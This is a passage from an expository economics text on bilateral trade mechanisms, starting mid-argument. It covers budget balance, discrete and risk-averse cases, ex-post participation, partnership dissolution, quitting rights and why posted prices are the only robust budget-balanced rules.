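In the linear equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson's auction, the seller's ask and the buyer's bid both rise by 2/3 of a dollar when that trader's own value rises by a dollar. Whether the bid is at least as high as the ask therefore depends only on b − s, as the second-best rule requires.

The auction also has exact budget balance, and neither a buyer with value 0 nor a seller with value 1 ever trades, so both gain nothing. The surplus formula must therefore equal zero. Apart from k = 1, where there is no trade, this happens only at k = 1/4. So in any equilibrium with these properties, a sale occurs exactly when b is at least s + 1/4.

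If the price were the buyer's bid instead of the midpoint, the auction would work like a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer, and a sale would take place when b is at least 2s. A seller with value 0.6 and a buyer with value 0.9 would not trade, despite potential gains of 0.3, while a seller with value 0.05 and a buyer with value 0.15 would trade for gains of only 0.1. Sales would still have average gains of 1/2, but their probability would fall from 9/32 to 1/4, so expected gains would fall from 9/64 to 1/8.

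### Balancing the budget exactly

This analysis averages the surplus over all profiles, but the same trades are possible when the budget must balance exactly at every profile. Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, gave a simple proof for the case where types are independent and traders decide whether to take part at the interim stage.

Liu and colleagues give an explicit payment rule that works for any independent distributions, including discrete ones. Start from any mechanism that is BIC and interim IR, with expected payments P_B(b) by the buyer and expected receipts P_S(s) by the seller. Keep the same trades, but have the buyer pay the seller:

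P_B(b) + P_S(s) − E[P_B(b)]

The budget now balances exactly. For the seller, the first and last terms cancel on average, so he still expects to receive P_S(s). For the buyer, the last two terms average E[P_S(s)] − E[P_B(b)], which is the negative of the original mechanism's expected surplus, so she expects to pay P_B(b) minus that surplus. This discount does not depend on her report, so her incentives do not change, and it can only make her more willing to take part.

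Independence is essential here because if a buyer could infer something about the seller's value from her own, her expectation of P_S(s) would depend on her type, and the discount would no longer be the same for every type.

Under BIC and interim IR, the designer can always return a surplus to the traders in this way, so withholding part of the buyer's payment never helps them. The broker's rule, for example, creates expected gains of 1/12, and the broker keeps half. Under the rearranged payments, the traders would make the same trades and keep all of the gains.

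Börgers and Norman interpret the equivalence in terms of the efficient allocation of risk. Exact balance moves the risk from the financier to the traders, who do not mind because they are risk neutral. In the uniform example, applying the construction to the second best gives Myerson and Satterthwaite's payment rule, A(b) − C(s) + 9/64, which violates ex-post IR.

### Values with gaps between them

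Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example showing that the theorem depends on positive densities. The object is worth $1 or $4 to the seller and $0 or $3 to the buyer, each with probability one half. The only worthwhile sale is between the $1 seller and the $3 buyer. At a posted price of $2, these two trade, while the $4 seller and the $0 buyer refuse. This mechanism is efficient, DSIC and ex-post IR, with exact budget balance.

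The seller needs no information rent in this example because a seller who claims $4 never sells. In other examples with discrete values, the seller does need a rent. In Myerson's earlier example, the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. If every worthwhile sale took place, the $80 seller would sell half of the time, so the $0 seller would need to gain at least $40 to report honestly. The $100 buyer would also need to gain at least $40. Each of these types occurs half of the time, so their combined rents would average at least $40, while the gains from trade average only $35. Efficient trade would therefore require an average subsidy of at least $5.

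Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that their own example of efficient trade fails if the traders' values have any positive density, however small, over the two ranges. Suppose each trader's value has a 1% chance of being drawn uniformly from that trader's range, which is $1 to $4 for the seller and $0 to $3 for the buyer. An efficient mechanism must now sometimes arrange sales for sellers with values just below $3, and the $1 seller can imitate them. The minimum subsidy jumps from zero to about $0.50, equal to the entire expected gains from trade.

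A designer who accepts slightly less than full efficiency avoids this expense. The posted price of $2 still needs no subsidy and realises 99.7% of the gains from trade. The minimum subsidy is therefore a poor guide to how much trade private information prevents, and the second best is a better one.

### Risk aversion and wealth effects

Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money he has and whether or not he has the object. This assumption, called quasi-linear utility, is reasonable for a used piano but less so for a house or a family business. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that efficient trade is sometimes possible when this assumption fails.

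In the paper's simplest example, a trader with m dollars has utility m without the object and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is private information and lies between 0 and 1. Money is therefore worth more to whoever has the object. Suppose the seller starts with the object and $40, and the buyer starts with $60. With probability 0.4, the mechanism gives the seller the object and all $100, and otherwise it gives both to the buyer. The seller's expected utility is 0.4 × (1 + θ) × 100 = (1 + θ) × 40, the same as if he stays out. The buyer's expected utility is (1 + θ) × 60, which is at least the 60 she gets by staying out. The traders have no reason to lie because their reports don't affect the outcome.

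Garratt and Pycia define efficiency more broadly, calling an outcome efficient if no other outcome, including a lottery, would make one trader better off without making the other worse off. With quasi-linear utility, this amounts to giving the object to the trader who values it more. In their example, however, the object may end up with a seller whose θ is 0 even though the buyer's is 1. The participation guarantee also holds only on average over the lottery, since the loser ends up with neither money nor the object.

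Their main theorem covers traders who are risk averse and would pay more for the object if they were richer. For almost any initial division of the money, a BIC and interim IR mechanism can achieve efficient trade without a subsidy if the traders' utilities do not depend too strongly on their private information. Efficient trade is easier in this setting because the traders have more to gain, and the additional gains can help pay the information rents. Two traders with equal values gain nothing from a sale under quasi-linear utility, but if willingness to pay rises with wealth, they can still benefit from a lottery that gives the buyer a small chance of getting the object and pays the seller if the seller keeps it.

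Garratt and Pycia also work through an example in which private information matters much more. Each trader's utility is the logarithm of their money, plus θ if they have the object, with θ uniform between 2 and 100. There is an efficient mechanism that even the most reluctant types strictly prefer to staying out. But the buyer starts with all but about one part in 10²² of the money, so the example establishes a theoretical possibility and is little evidence about ordinary sales.

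*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2023), a later version, makes the stronger practical claim that two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information when risk aversion and other parameters take empirically grounded values. Garratt and Pycia acknowledged in the earlier version that the scope for efficient trade shrinks as utility approaches the quasi-linear case, so the original theorem remains a good guide when the object is worth little compared with the traders' wealth.

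These results also rely more heavily on Bayesian incentives than VCG does. The lottery over the object and all the money is DSIC, but Garratt and Pycia proved that if efficiency requires a lottery and leaves both traders with some money, then for almost all utility functions no efficient mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible.

### More than one asset

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) keep quasi-linear utility but let two traders negotiate over two assets. Each trader privately knows their own value for each asset alone and for the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of the separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

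Figueroa and Skreta use the same budget test as for a single object. An efficient BIC mechanism with voluntary participation and exact balance exists if and only if VCG has no expected deficit once the designer sets each trader's fixed payment as low as participation allows. In the table, "possible" means that efficient trade is possible for some distributions of values, but not all.

| | One trader owns both assets | Each trader owns one asset |
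|---|---|---|
| Different assets, complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Different assets, substitutes | Possible | Impossible |
| Identical assets, complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Identical assets, substitutes | Impossible | Possible |

Trade can be efficient when complementary assets have separate owners. Suppose two traders own one asset each. Either asset alone is worth at most $1 to either trader, while the pair is worth between $10 and $12. The traders can pool their assets and hold an auction in which the higher bidder gets the pair and pays the lower bid. That payment is at least $10, enough to give each trader $5 for contributing an asset. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, neither trader ends up worse off, and there is no deficit. This works because the assets certainly belong together, even though it is uncertain who should own them, and the gains from combining them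 are large enough to pay the information rents.

Identical assets with separate owners resemble a partnership with equal shares. The traders most reluctant to take part have intermediate values, so it costs less to persuade them. When the assets are complements, efficient trade is always possible if the two traders' values have the same distribution.

Substitutes with a single owner are a weaker exception to the theorem. Efficient trade is possible in that case only if owning both assets can be worse than owning one, and the owner cannot discard the other at no cost. Figueroa and Skreta suggest patents with maintenance fees and assets that come with debt as examples. The owner of such a pair may be better off after giving one asset up, so she needs little incentive to take part.

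## Whether ex-post participation reduces trade under Bayesian incentives

When the budget only has to balance on average, a designer can give traders ex-post IR without losing any trade. If it must balance exactly, no money can change hands without a sale, because neither trader may lose and nobody else may contribute. When there is a sale, the buyer pays the seller a single price, which must lie between s and b. Under BIC, the designer therefore needs prices within these limits that still give every type the average payment needed for truthful reporting.

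### Many prices with the same averages

A small example shows how much choice the designer has. Suppose the object is worth $0, $1, $2, $3 or $4 to each trader, all equally likely, and a sale should take place whenever b exceeds s. The expected gains from trade are $0.80, and the information rents under BIC add up to at least $0.80, so efficient trade is just possible. Every type's average payment is then fixed. These prices produce the right averages:

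| | $1 buyer | $2 buyer | $3 buyer | $4 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 seller | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| $1 seller | No sale | $1.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| $2 seller | No sale | No sale | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $3 seller | No sale | No sale | No sale | $3.00 |

The $4 buyer buys from four of the five seller types and pays them $10 in total, for a total gain of $6. If she claims $3, she buys from three of them for $6 in total and also gains $6. Claiming $2 or $1 would reduce her total gain to $5 or $3. The other types have no reason to lie either, and every price is between the buyer's and seller's values.

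The designer could add $1 to the price when the $0 seller meets the $2 buyer, the $1 seller meets the $4 buyer, or the $2 seller meets the $3 buyer. She could then subtract $1 when the $0 seller meets the $3 buyer, the $1 seller meets the $2 buyer, or the $2 seller meets the $4 buyer. Each affected trader faces one increase and one equal decrease, so the average prices do not change and the mechanism remains BIC. But the $3 buyer would now pay the $2 seller $3.50, which is $0.50 more than her value. With an adjustment of $0.50 or less in either direction, nobody loses.

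With continuous values, the conditions on average payments become a system of equations that also has many solutions. One of them is Myerson and Satterthwaite's payment rule for the second best, which violates ex-post IR. In *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* (1991), Thomas Gresik derived sufficient conditions, for independent private values, under which the second-best trades have a payment rule that ensures neither trader loses at any profile. His proof constructs the payments explicitly.

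The published review describes these conditions as weak and says that a related result of Gresik's covers a "large open class of trader beliefs". Because the class is open, the result survives any small enough change in the distributions. The second best is therefore compatible with ex-post IR beyond the case of uniform values, where the split-the-difference rule achieves both.

When each trader has finitely many types, there is an exact test for whether suitable prices exist. Under ex-post IR and exact balance, the buyer and seller in each sale split the gains from it, and neither share can be negative. The combined expected gains of any group of buyer and seller types must therefore be at least the expected gains from sales within the group. Conversely, by Hall's theorem on matching, if every group meets this condition and the expected gains of all types add up to the gains from trade,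 there are prices that give each type its required average gain without causing anyone a loss.

### Efficient trade with finitely many values

The five-value example is a borderline case. If $5 becomes a sixth possible value for both traders, with all six equally likely, the expected gains from trade are about $0.97 and the rents are at least $1.11, so efficient trade fails even under interim IR. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, studied a class of mechanisms with equally likely values and found that efficient trade under ex-post IR is possible only if the number of values is small. The maximum number depends on the prior.

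Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the probabilities as well as the number of values. *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values* (Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2016) shows that, for any discrete values, there are strictly positive probabilities that make efficient trade possible under BIC and interim IR. In the continuous model, no positive densities over overlapping ranges make this possible.

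An example with values from Manea and Maskin (2020) shows why. The object is worth $0.50 or $3 to the seller and $1 or $4 to the buyer, so a sale is worthwhile unless the $3 seller meets the $1 buyer. If each of the four values has probability one half, the rents exceed the gains from trade by $0.125 on average. If the buyer's value is $4 with probability only one quarter, the $0.50 seller has less reason to claim $3, because only the $4 buyer would buy from a $3 seller. The expected gains are then $0.75 and the rents are at least $0.69, so efficient trade is possible.

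It is also possible under ex-post IR, for example with these prices:

- The $0.50 seller and the $1 buyer trade at $1.
- The $0.50 seller and the $4 buyer trade at $1.75.
- The $3 seller and the $4 buyer trade at $3.

A seller with a cost of $0.50 expects to gain $0.69 by reporting it honestly, compared with $0.63 by claiming $3. A buyer with a value of $4 expects to gain $1.63 by reporting it honestly, compared with $1.50 by claiming $1. In this example, moving from interim to ex-post IR does not reduce trade.

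### Rules that ex-post participation excludes

Ex-post IR rules out some mechanisms that interim IR allows. In the uniform example, the broker's trades occur only if b is at least s + 1/2. Information rents use up half of these trades' expected gains of 1/12, and under interim IR the designer can return the remaining 1/24 to the traders.

Under ex-post IR, this is impossible. A buyer with value 0 never trades, so she receives nothing, and BIC then fixes the expected gains of all other buyers. The same argument, starting from the seller with value 1, fixes the sellers' expected gains. Nobody can receive the remaining 1/24 without giving someone a reason to lie, so the designer would have to let the buyer pay more than the seller receives, which violates exact balance.

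In the uniform example, the average gain from a sale is therefore exactly 1/2 in every mechanism that combines BIC, ex-post IR and exact balance. Under interim IR, the average can be higher. The rules that ex-post IR excludes because their average is higher are more selective than necessary, and they do not include the second-best rule.

A stronger requirement does exclude useful rules. Flesch and colleagues also consider mechanisms that leave no ex-post regret on or off the equilibrium path, so the guarantee must hold even when traders are not honest. For a class they call threshold trading rules, they find that interim implementation rules out only inefficient trade, while ex-post implementation can achieve only what a posted price can.

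### Dividing an asset between partners

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who own equal shares of an asset can always give all of it to whoever values it most, with BIC, interim IR and exact balance, if their values are independent draws from the same distribution. Galavotti and colleagues proved that this result also holds with ex-post IR instead of interim IR.

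For two partners with private values, suppose the winner's value is v₁ and the loser's is v₂, and let F be the distribution of each partner's value. The winner buys the loser's half share at this price for the whole asset:

p = v₁ − ∫ F(t) dt, from t = v₂ to t = v₁

The winner pays half of p, since he buys half of the asset. F lies between 0 and 1, so the integral lies between 0 and v₁ − v₂. The price therefore lies between v₂ and v₁, so neither partner regrets taking part.

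Galavotti and colleagues derive the price from a Groves scheme in which the loser receives v₁ and the winner pays nothing. Honesty is a dominant strategy in this scheme, but the scheme runs a deficit of v₁. If the partners share the deficit equally, the winner in effect pays the loser v₁/2. This balances the budget, but each partner's report can now change his own contribution, which distorts his incentives. To correct this, each partner receives from the other the average contribution that his own report implies. The difference between these two payments is half of the integral in the price formula. With these corrections, honesty is optimal on average, but it is not a dominant strategy.

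The expected-externality mechanism belongs to the same family, but each partner bears all of his own Groves payment instead of half of the deficit. An average that depends only on the loser's report then replaces the payment to him, and the two partners' averages nearly cancel when their values are close. This is why the loser received only about 0.01 in the earlier example with values of 0.50 and 0.52. Under the price formula, he would receive about 0.255. Under that formula, the payment does not shrink towards zero as the values converge, so the loser always receives at least what his half share is worth to him.

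When three or more partners share the Groves deficit equally, the winner and the partner with the second-highest value are protected, but a partner with a lower value may lose by taking part. Galavotti and colleagues adjust the shares of the deficit to prevent this, so their result holds for any number of equal partners. With private values, their mechanism coincides with one that Yuji Fujinaka proposed in 2006 to ensure that no participant would prefer another's outcome to his own.

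When ownership is unequal, Galavotti and colleagues' method, with fixed shares of the deficit, works only in restrictive cases. In one of them, the first partner's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the second's is uniform between a and 1 + a, and the first owns (1 − a)/2 of the asset. They leave more general conditions to future research, but a simple calculation shows that ex-post IR can prevent an efficient division that interim IR allows.

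Suppose one partner owns a quarter of the asset and the other three quarters, and both values are uniform between 0 and 1. Under BIC, efficient division gives a partner with value v an expected payoff of v²/2 plus a constant. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so exact balance requires the constants to add up to 1/3. Interim IR requires a constant of at least 1/32 for the minority partner and 9/32 for the majority partner. These minimums add up to 5/16, less than 1/3, so interim IR is possible.

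Minority partners with values below 1/2 meet majority partners with values above 1/2 in a quarter of all cases. Transferring the quarter share to the majority partner in these cases creates an average gain of 1/8, or 1/32 averaged over all cases. Under ex-post IR, these types together would have to gain at least 1/32 over their original shares. But BIC and exact balance give them a combined gain of only 1/48, however the designer divides the constants. Therefore, no efficient mechanism for these partners can combine BIC, ex-post IR and exact balance.

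### Losses in larger markets

Even where giving up ex-post IR makes trade more efficient, the gain can be small compared with some traders' losses. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) compares two mechanisms for markets with m buyers and m sellers, each of whom wants to trade one item.

In the buyer's-bid double auction, the price is the (m + 1)th lowest of the traders' 2m offers. Honesty is a dominant strategy for sellers. Buyers, however, bid below their values because a buyer's own bid may set the price, so some worthwhile sales fail. The auction satisfies ex-post IR and exact budget balance.

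The alternative mechanism achieves every worthwhile sale with Bayesian incentives but balances its budget only on average. It relies on correlation between the traders' values. In the numerical example, every value is the sum of a common component and an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A buyer who does not trade still has to pay, and this happens to half of the buyers on average.

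| Buyers and sellers on each side | Potential gains from trade | Share lost in the auction | Loss to a buyer who fails to trade in the efficient mechanism | That loss per dollar of added gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.327 | 7.9% | 0.571 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2.901 | 1.6% | 0.402 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 6.081 | 0.26% | 0.317 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 12.460 | 0.06% | 0.272 | 34.1 |

With 16 traders on each side, switching from the auction to the efficient mechanism adds about 0.008 to the total gains, while each buyer who fails to trade loses 0.272. As the market grows, this loss approaches 0.228. The last column shows how much an individual buyer may have to risk for a small improvement in total gains. It is not a ratio of social costs to benefits, because the payments only move money between people.

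The financier also bears a risk. With 16 traders on each side, the budget has a standard deviation of 1.96, and the worst possible deficit is 16.2, more than the expected gains from trade. Satterthwaite and colleagues add that a mechanism that pays people who fail to trade may attract fraudulent sellers with nothing to sell. Ex-post IR with exact balance removes this incentive, because nobody receives money without a sale.

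These figures do not measure the efficiency lost to ex-post IR when values are independent, because full efficiency is then impossible under interim IR too. For that case, Satterthwaite and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Satterthwaite and Williams. Across all the trading environments they considered, no mechanism with BIC, interim IR and balance on average approaches efficiency at a faster rate than the buyer's-bid double auction. Interim IR may still allow a somewhat better mechanism at a given market size, but it does not improve that rate.

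### The right to quit after any report

Ex-post IR ensures that honest traders never want to quit, but a right to quit also helps traders who lie. If traders have this right, the incentive conditions must deter misreporting followed by quitting, as well as misreporting without quitting.

Quitting rights are common. In *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* (2007), Compte and Jehiel give the example of labour contracts, which usually let employees leave after signing but restrict employers' ability to replace them. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (2009), they consider a veto that guarantees each party at least its outside option whatever happens, and illustrate how this differs from ex-post participation.

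Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri (2014), in *The Role of Commitment in Bilateral Trade*, study a buyer who can reject an offer after seeing its terms. If she knows what the object is worth to her, she can tell from the price alone whether she would lose. Requiring her to be willing to accept an offer after honest play is then the same as requiring ex-post IR. The two requirements differ if the seller knows something that affects the object's value to her, because she may accept a price that looks reasonable and regret it later.

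The partnership mechanism shows how a right to quit can undermine honesty. With two equal partners and uniform values, a partner with value 1/4 who reports honestly expects to gain 7/96 compared with keeping his half share. He could instead report 1/2. If the other partner's value is below 1/2, he then wins the asset at a price of at least 3/8, which is more than it is worth to him, so he quits and keeps his half share. If the other partner's value is above 1/2, he sells his half share at a higher price than if he had reported honestly.

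If he can quit, this lie raises his expected gain from 7/96 to 8/96. The lie also prevents some efficient transfers, since both partners keep their shares whenever he quits. Galavotti and colleagues prove that their mechanism fails this test for uniform private values, although it satisfies ex-post IR. Their result does not rule out another mechanism that would work.

The split-the-difference rule passes the test in the uniform example. Suppose a buyer with value b reports r. A sale takes place if s is at most r − 1/4, at the price (s + r + 1/2)/3. She quits if this price exceeds b, so she buys only if s is also at most:

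m = 3b − r − 1/2

If she sometimes quits, her expected gain is m²/6 when m is positive and zero otherwise. Since m falls as r rises, exaggerating more makes her worse off, so she does better to lower her report until she never has to quit. The right to quit then no longer matters, and the ordinary BIC conditions make honesty her best choice.

For example, an honest buyer with value 0.5 expects to gain about 0.031. If she reports 0.9 and cannot quit, she expects to lose about 0.049. If she can quit, she expects to gain about 0.002, still much less than she gets from honesty. A buyer with a value below 1/4 cannot gain by misreporting either, because any report that leads to a sale sets a price above her value. The same reasoning applies to sellers, with the directions reversed.

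Whether the second best can still be achieved despite such refusals for other distributions is closely related to a conjecture by Matthews and Postlewaite (1989), in *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions*, that if the traders can communicate before making sealed offers, the auction has an equilibrium that achieves the second best. A buyer in such an auction can exaggerate during the conversation and then offer too little for a sale, so the equilibrium must deter a lie followed by a refusal, just as a mechanism with a right to quit must.

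Gresik's 1991 results confirm the conjecture for the large open class of beliefs mentioned earlier. Forges later made the connection with vetoes explicit in *Ex Post Individually Rational Trading Mechanisms* (1998). She extended the sealed-bid auction to one seller and several potential buyers and defined a kind of equilibrium with communication that she called self-fulfilling. These equilibria are equivalent to mechanisms that remain incentive compatible when traders can veto the result. So for the beliefs Gresik's result covers, traders can keep the right to refuse a bad price without giving up any second-best trade.

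## What dominant strategies and an exact budget allow: posted prices

Requiring dominant strategies does not reduce trade if the budget only has to balance on average, and requiring exact balance does not reduce trade if the incentives only have to be Bayesian. But Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that combine DSIC and ex-post IR with exact balance. The designer sets a price in advance, and the traders exchange the object at that price if both agree. The designer may also draw the price at random, as long as the draw does not depend on the traders' reports.

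Posted prices clearly satisfy all three conditions. A trader can only hurt himself by refusing a good price or accepting a bad one, nobody has to trade at a loss, and the seller receives what the buyer pays. It is harder to show that no other mechanism satisfies all three.

### Why the price cannot respond to the reports

In a mechanism without lotteries, the designer only has to choose who trades and at what price, because money changes hands only in a sale.

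Dobzinski and Shaulker give a short argument, which they describe as well known. In their one-sided mechanisms, the price cannot depend on the report of the trader who has a dominant strategy. So when both traders have dominant strategies, the price cannot depend on either report.

This rules out different prices even for sales with no trader in common. Suppose a seller with value 0.1 sells to a buyer with value 0.4, and a seller with value 0.6 sells to a buyer with value 0.9. Under DSIC, raising b or lowering s never prevents a sale, so the 0.1 seller must also sell to the 0.9 buyer. That sale has the same seller as the first and the same buyer as the second, so all three must have the same price. But the 0.4 buyer would pay at most 0.4 and the 0.6 seller would accept no less than 0.6, so the mechanism cannot arrange both original sales.

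Any two sales are linked in this way, so there is a single price p. The mechanism must also arrange a sale whenever s < p < b. If some seller sells to some buyer at p, any buyer with a value above p could imitate that buyer, so she must be able to buy from the same seller. Any seller with a value below p could then imitate the first seller, so he must be able to sell to her too.

Yoon (2021) reaches the same conclusion from threshold payments in *Robust double auction mechanisms*. Each trader's threshold depends only on the other trader's report, so if the two thresholds are equal in every sale, they cannot depend on either report.

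### Lotteries over prices

A randomized mechanism can let the probability of a sale rise gradually with the gains from trade, but requiring the budget to balance exactly removes the extra freedom this seems to give the designer.

Under ex-post IR and exact balance, no sale can occur if s exceeds b, and both traders gain nothing if s equals b. The DSIC formulas then determine both traders' gains at every profile, and these must add up to the gains from trade:

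(b − s)·x(s, b) = ∫ₛᵇ x(s, z) dz + ∫ₛᵇ x(z, b) dz

The first integral is the buyer's information rent and the second is the seller's. The equation is restrictive. If the probability of a sale is (b − s)ᵏ, for example, each integral is 1/(k + 1) of the left-hand side, so the equation holds only if k is 1. If k is 2, the rents use up two thirds of the gains, and the buyer pays more than the seller receives. If k is 1/2, the rents exceed the gains by a third, and the mechanism runs a deficit. The case k = 1 is the familiar mechanism that draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1.

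If x is smooth, a few steps of calculus give the general solution. Dividing the equation by b − s and letting b approach s gives x(s, s) = 2x(s, s), so x(s, s) is zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to b then gives:

(b − s)·∂x(s, b)/∂b = ∫ₛᵇ ∂x(z, b)/∂b dz

Differentiating again, this time with respect to s, leaves:

(b − s)·∂²x(s, b)/∂s∂b = 0

An increase in the buyer's value therefore raises the probability of a sale by the same amount whichever seller she faces, as long as his value is below hers. It follows that x is a function of b plus a function of s. Since x(s, s) is zero, the two functions must cancel when b equals s:

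x(s, b) = G(b) − G(s)

G never falls and rises by at most 1 in total, so the mechanism can use it as the distribution of a random price. The price then falls between s and b, where both traders accept it, with probability G(b) − G(s). The expected payments match too, since the buyer pays ∫ₛᵇ z dG(z) on average, which is the expected price if rejected prices count as zero. If G rises by less than 1 in total, the remaining probability goes to a price at which no one would trade.

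According to Čopič and Ponsatí, Hagerty and Rogerson proved this for mechanisms that have differentiable prices and probabilities, use no lotteries, or are step functions. Čopič and Ponsatí proved it without these conditions.

Čopič and Ponsatí start their proof with step functions. Suppose the buyer has reported 0.9. Sellers with values up to 0.4 sell with probability 0.7, and those with values between 0.4 and 0.6 sell with probability 0.2, at a price of 0.6. A seller with value 0.4 must be indifferent between these two offers, so the average price in the first must be about 0.457. A lottery that sets a price of 0.4 with probability 0.5, a price of 0.6 with probability 0.2, and otherwise allows no sale has the same effect. Čopič and Ponsatí approximate any other mechanism with increasingly fine steps. They then show that the lotteries found from the seller's side and the buyer's side must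 be the same, so the lottery depends on neither report.

The theorem does not depend on the prior or require the two values to be independent, but it does not determine which price the designer should choose. Čopič and Ponsatí call a mechanism optimal if no other mechanism with the same guarantees leaves both traders at least as well off at every profile and better off at some. Every lottery over prices is optimal in this sense if it never draws a price that nobody would accept, because any different lottery makes some trader worse off at some profile. To choose among these lotteries, the designer needs a belief about the traders' values or a further criterion, such as minimising the largest possible regret.

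### What a posted price achieves in the uniform example

At a price of p, the seller accepts with probability p and the buyer with probability 1 − p. When both accept, the average gain is 1/2, so the expected gains from trade are:

p(1 − p)/2

The best posted price is 1/2, which yields expected gains of 1/8, or 75% of the first best of 1/6. The second best under BIC is 9/64, or 84%. Requiring dominant strategies and exact budget balance therefore reduces expected gains by 1/64, a ninth of what is achievable under BIC. Čopič and Ponsatí report a loss of 5/32, more than half of the gains, but they take the second best to be 9/32. That number is the probability of a sale, and expected gains cannot exceed 1/6.

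A posted price blocks different trades than the second-best rule does. At a price of 1/2, a seller with value 0.1 and a buyer with value 0.4 do not trade, though they would gain a total of 0.3, while a seller with value 0.45 and a buyer with value 0.55 trade and gain a total of only 0.1. The second-best rule allows the first trade and blocks the second.

If the designer knows the distributions, a lottery over prices cannot beat the best single price, because its expected gains are an average of the gains at the prices it might draw. Drawing the price uniformly between 0 and 1 yields only 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.125 at the best price. Setting a single price slightly off the best one reduces the gains only a little, since a price of 0.4 still yields 0.12.

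Drexl and Kleiner (2015) note in *Optimal private good allocation* that when both traders' values have the same distribution, the best price is its mean. Raising the price p slightly brings in sellers and drives away buyers whose values are just above p. The average gain from trade with the new sellers is the expected amount by which the buyer's value exceeds p, counting zero if it does not. The average loss from the departing buyers is the expected amount by which p exceeds the seller's value, again counting zero if it does not. These two amounts are equal when p is the mean.

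A designer who gives only one trader a dominant strategy can do better in general, but not in the uniform example. Suppose the mechanism uses no lotteries and the buyer chooses an offer from the designer's list. By the integral formula, the expected gain of a buyer with value 1 equals the overall probability of a sale. If she offers q, her expected gain is (1 − q)q, which is at most 1/4, so the probability of a sale is also at most 1/4. Since the average gain from a sale is 1/2, the total expected gains cannot exceed 1/8. The same limit applies if the seller makes the offer. To approach 9/64, the designer has to use lotteries or give neither trader a dominant strategy.

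### Weaker participation guarantees

Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem assumes ex-post IR. It still holds under interim IR if both traders' values range over the same interval and both priors reach its ends, because interim IR then implies ex-post IR under DSIC and exact balance.

Let the interval of values run from 0 to 1, and let c = x(1, 0) be the probability of the most wasteful sale, from the highest-value seller to the lowest-value buyer. Under DSIC, x(1, b) and x(s, 0) are at least c for every b and s.

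A sale at the profile (1, b) destroys 1 − b, so the two traders' gains there add up to at most −(1 − b)c. The buyer's gain exceeds that of a buyer with value 0 by at least b·c, since this is the minimum information rent. The remainder is the seller's gain:

u_S(1, b) ≤ −c − u_B(1, 0)

The same reasoning at the profile (s, 0) gives:

u_B(s, 0) ≤ −c − u_S(1, 0)

Interim IR requires the left-hand sides to be at least zero on average, so both right-hand sides must be at least zero. Their sum is −2c minus the two traders' combined gain at (1, 0), which is −c. So −2c + c is at least zero, or in other words:

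x(1, 0) ≥ 2x(1, 0)

This is possible only if x(1, 0) is zero. The two right-hand sides are then nonnegative and add up to zero, so each is zero. A seller with value 1 therefore cannot gain at any profile. Since he must not lose on average, he cannot lose either, except perhaps against buyers who occur with probability zero.

This last gap closes because the priors reach the ends of the interval. If the seller with value 1 had any chance of selling to a buyer with a value below 1, every buyer with a higher value than that would receive a rent at the seller's expense, and such buyers occur with positive probability. So this seller gains exactly zero against every buyer. By the same argument, a buyer with value 0 gains exactly zero against every seller. Under DSIC, every other type gains at least as much at each profile as the extreme type on the same side of the market, so nobody loses on average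 over the mechanism's lottery. If payments are made only when a sale occurs, nobody loses in any draw of the lottery either.

Yoon also adds up the traders' gains at the extreme values to show that traders with those values gain nothing, but he assumes ex-post IR from the start, so the step is immediate.

The condition on the ranges is necessary. Suppose the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is uniform between 0.9 and 1.9. At a price of 0.8, every buyer accepts, and even a buyer with value 0.9 expects to gain 0.08. The designer could also make the buyer pay the seller an extra 0.05 whether or not they trade. The mechanism would still satisfy DSIC, interim IR and exact balance, but a buyer whose seller refused the price would lose 0.05. The extra payment does not increase trade in this case.

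In the uniform example, DSIC with exact balance allows gains of 1/8 under either participation guarantee. If lotteries are excluded, dropping the participation guarantee altogether does not raise this amount. Drexl and Kleiner study the more general problem of allocating an object between two people, and report that Shao and Zhou solved the symmetric case without any participation constraint. For distributions such as the uniform, the best mechanism is either a posted price or an option, which lets one person buy at a fixed price whether or not the other agrees. In the uniform example, an option for the buyer at 1/2 also yields 1/8. Under BIC, by contrast, dropping interim IR raises the attainable gains from 9/64 to the full 1/6.

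### Letting the buyer pay more than the seller receives

The designer can also relax exact budget balance to no deficit and burn any surplus. This never helps the traders under BIC, because he can return the surplus to them instead. Under DSIC, returning it may distort their incentives, so it is less obvious whether burning it could help them.

Drexl and Kleiner proved that, whatever the distributions of values, no deterministic mechanism with DSIC, ex-post IR and no deficit can achieve greater expected gains from trade than the best posted price. For any such mechanism, let b* be the lowest buyer value that trades with the lowest-value seller, and let s* be the highest seller value that trades with the highest-value buyer. When the lowest-value seller meets the highest-value buyer, the buyer pays at most b* and the seller receives at least s*. If s* were above b*, the mechanism would run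 a deficit, so s* is at most b*.

Every seller who ever trades has a value of at most s*, and every buyer who ever trades has a value of at least b*. A posted price of b* therefore produces every sale the original mechanism does, and possibly more, without burning money.

This proof relies on the seller's right to keep the object. Drexl and Kleiner give an example with an object that neither person owns, in which a deterministic mechanism that burns money does better than every posted price and every option. High values are rare in the example, so the mechanism seldom burns money, and the better allocation outweighs the loss.

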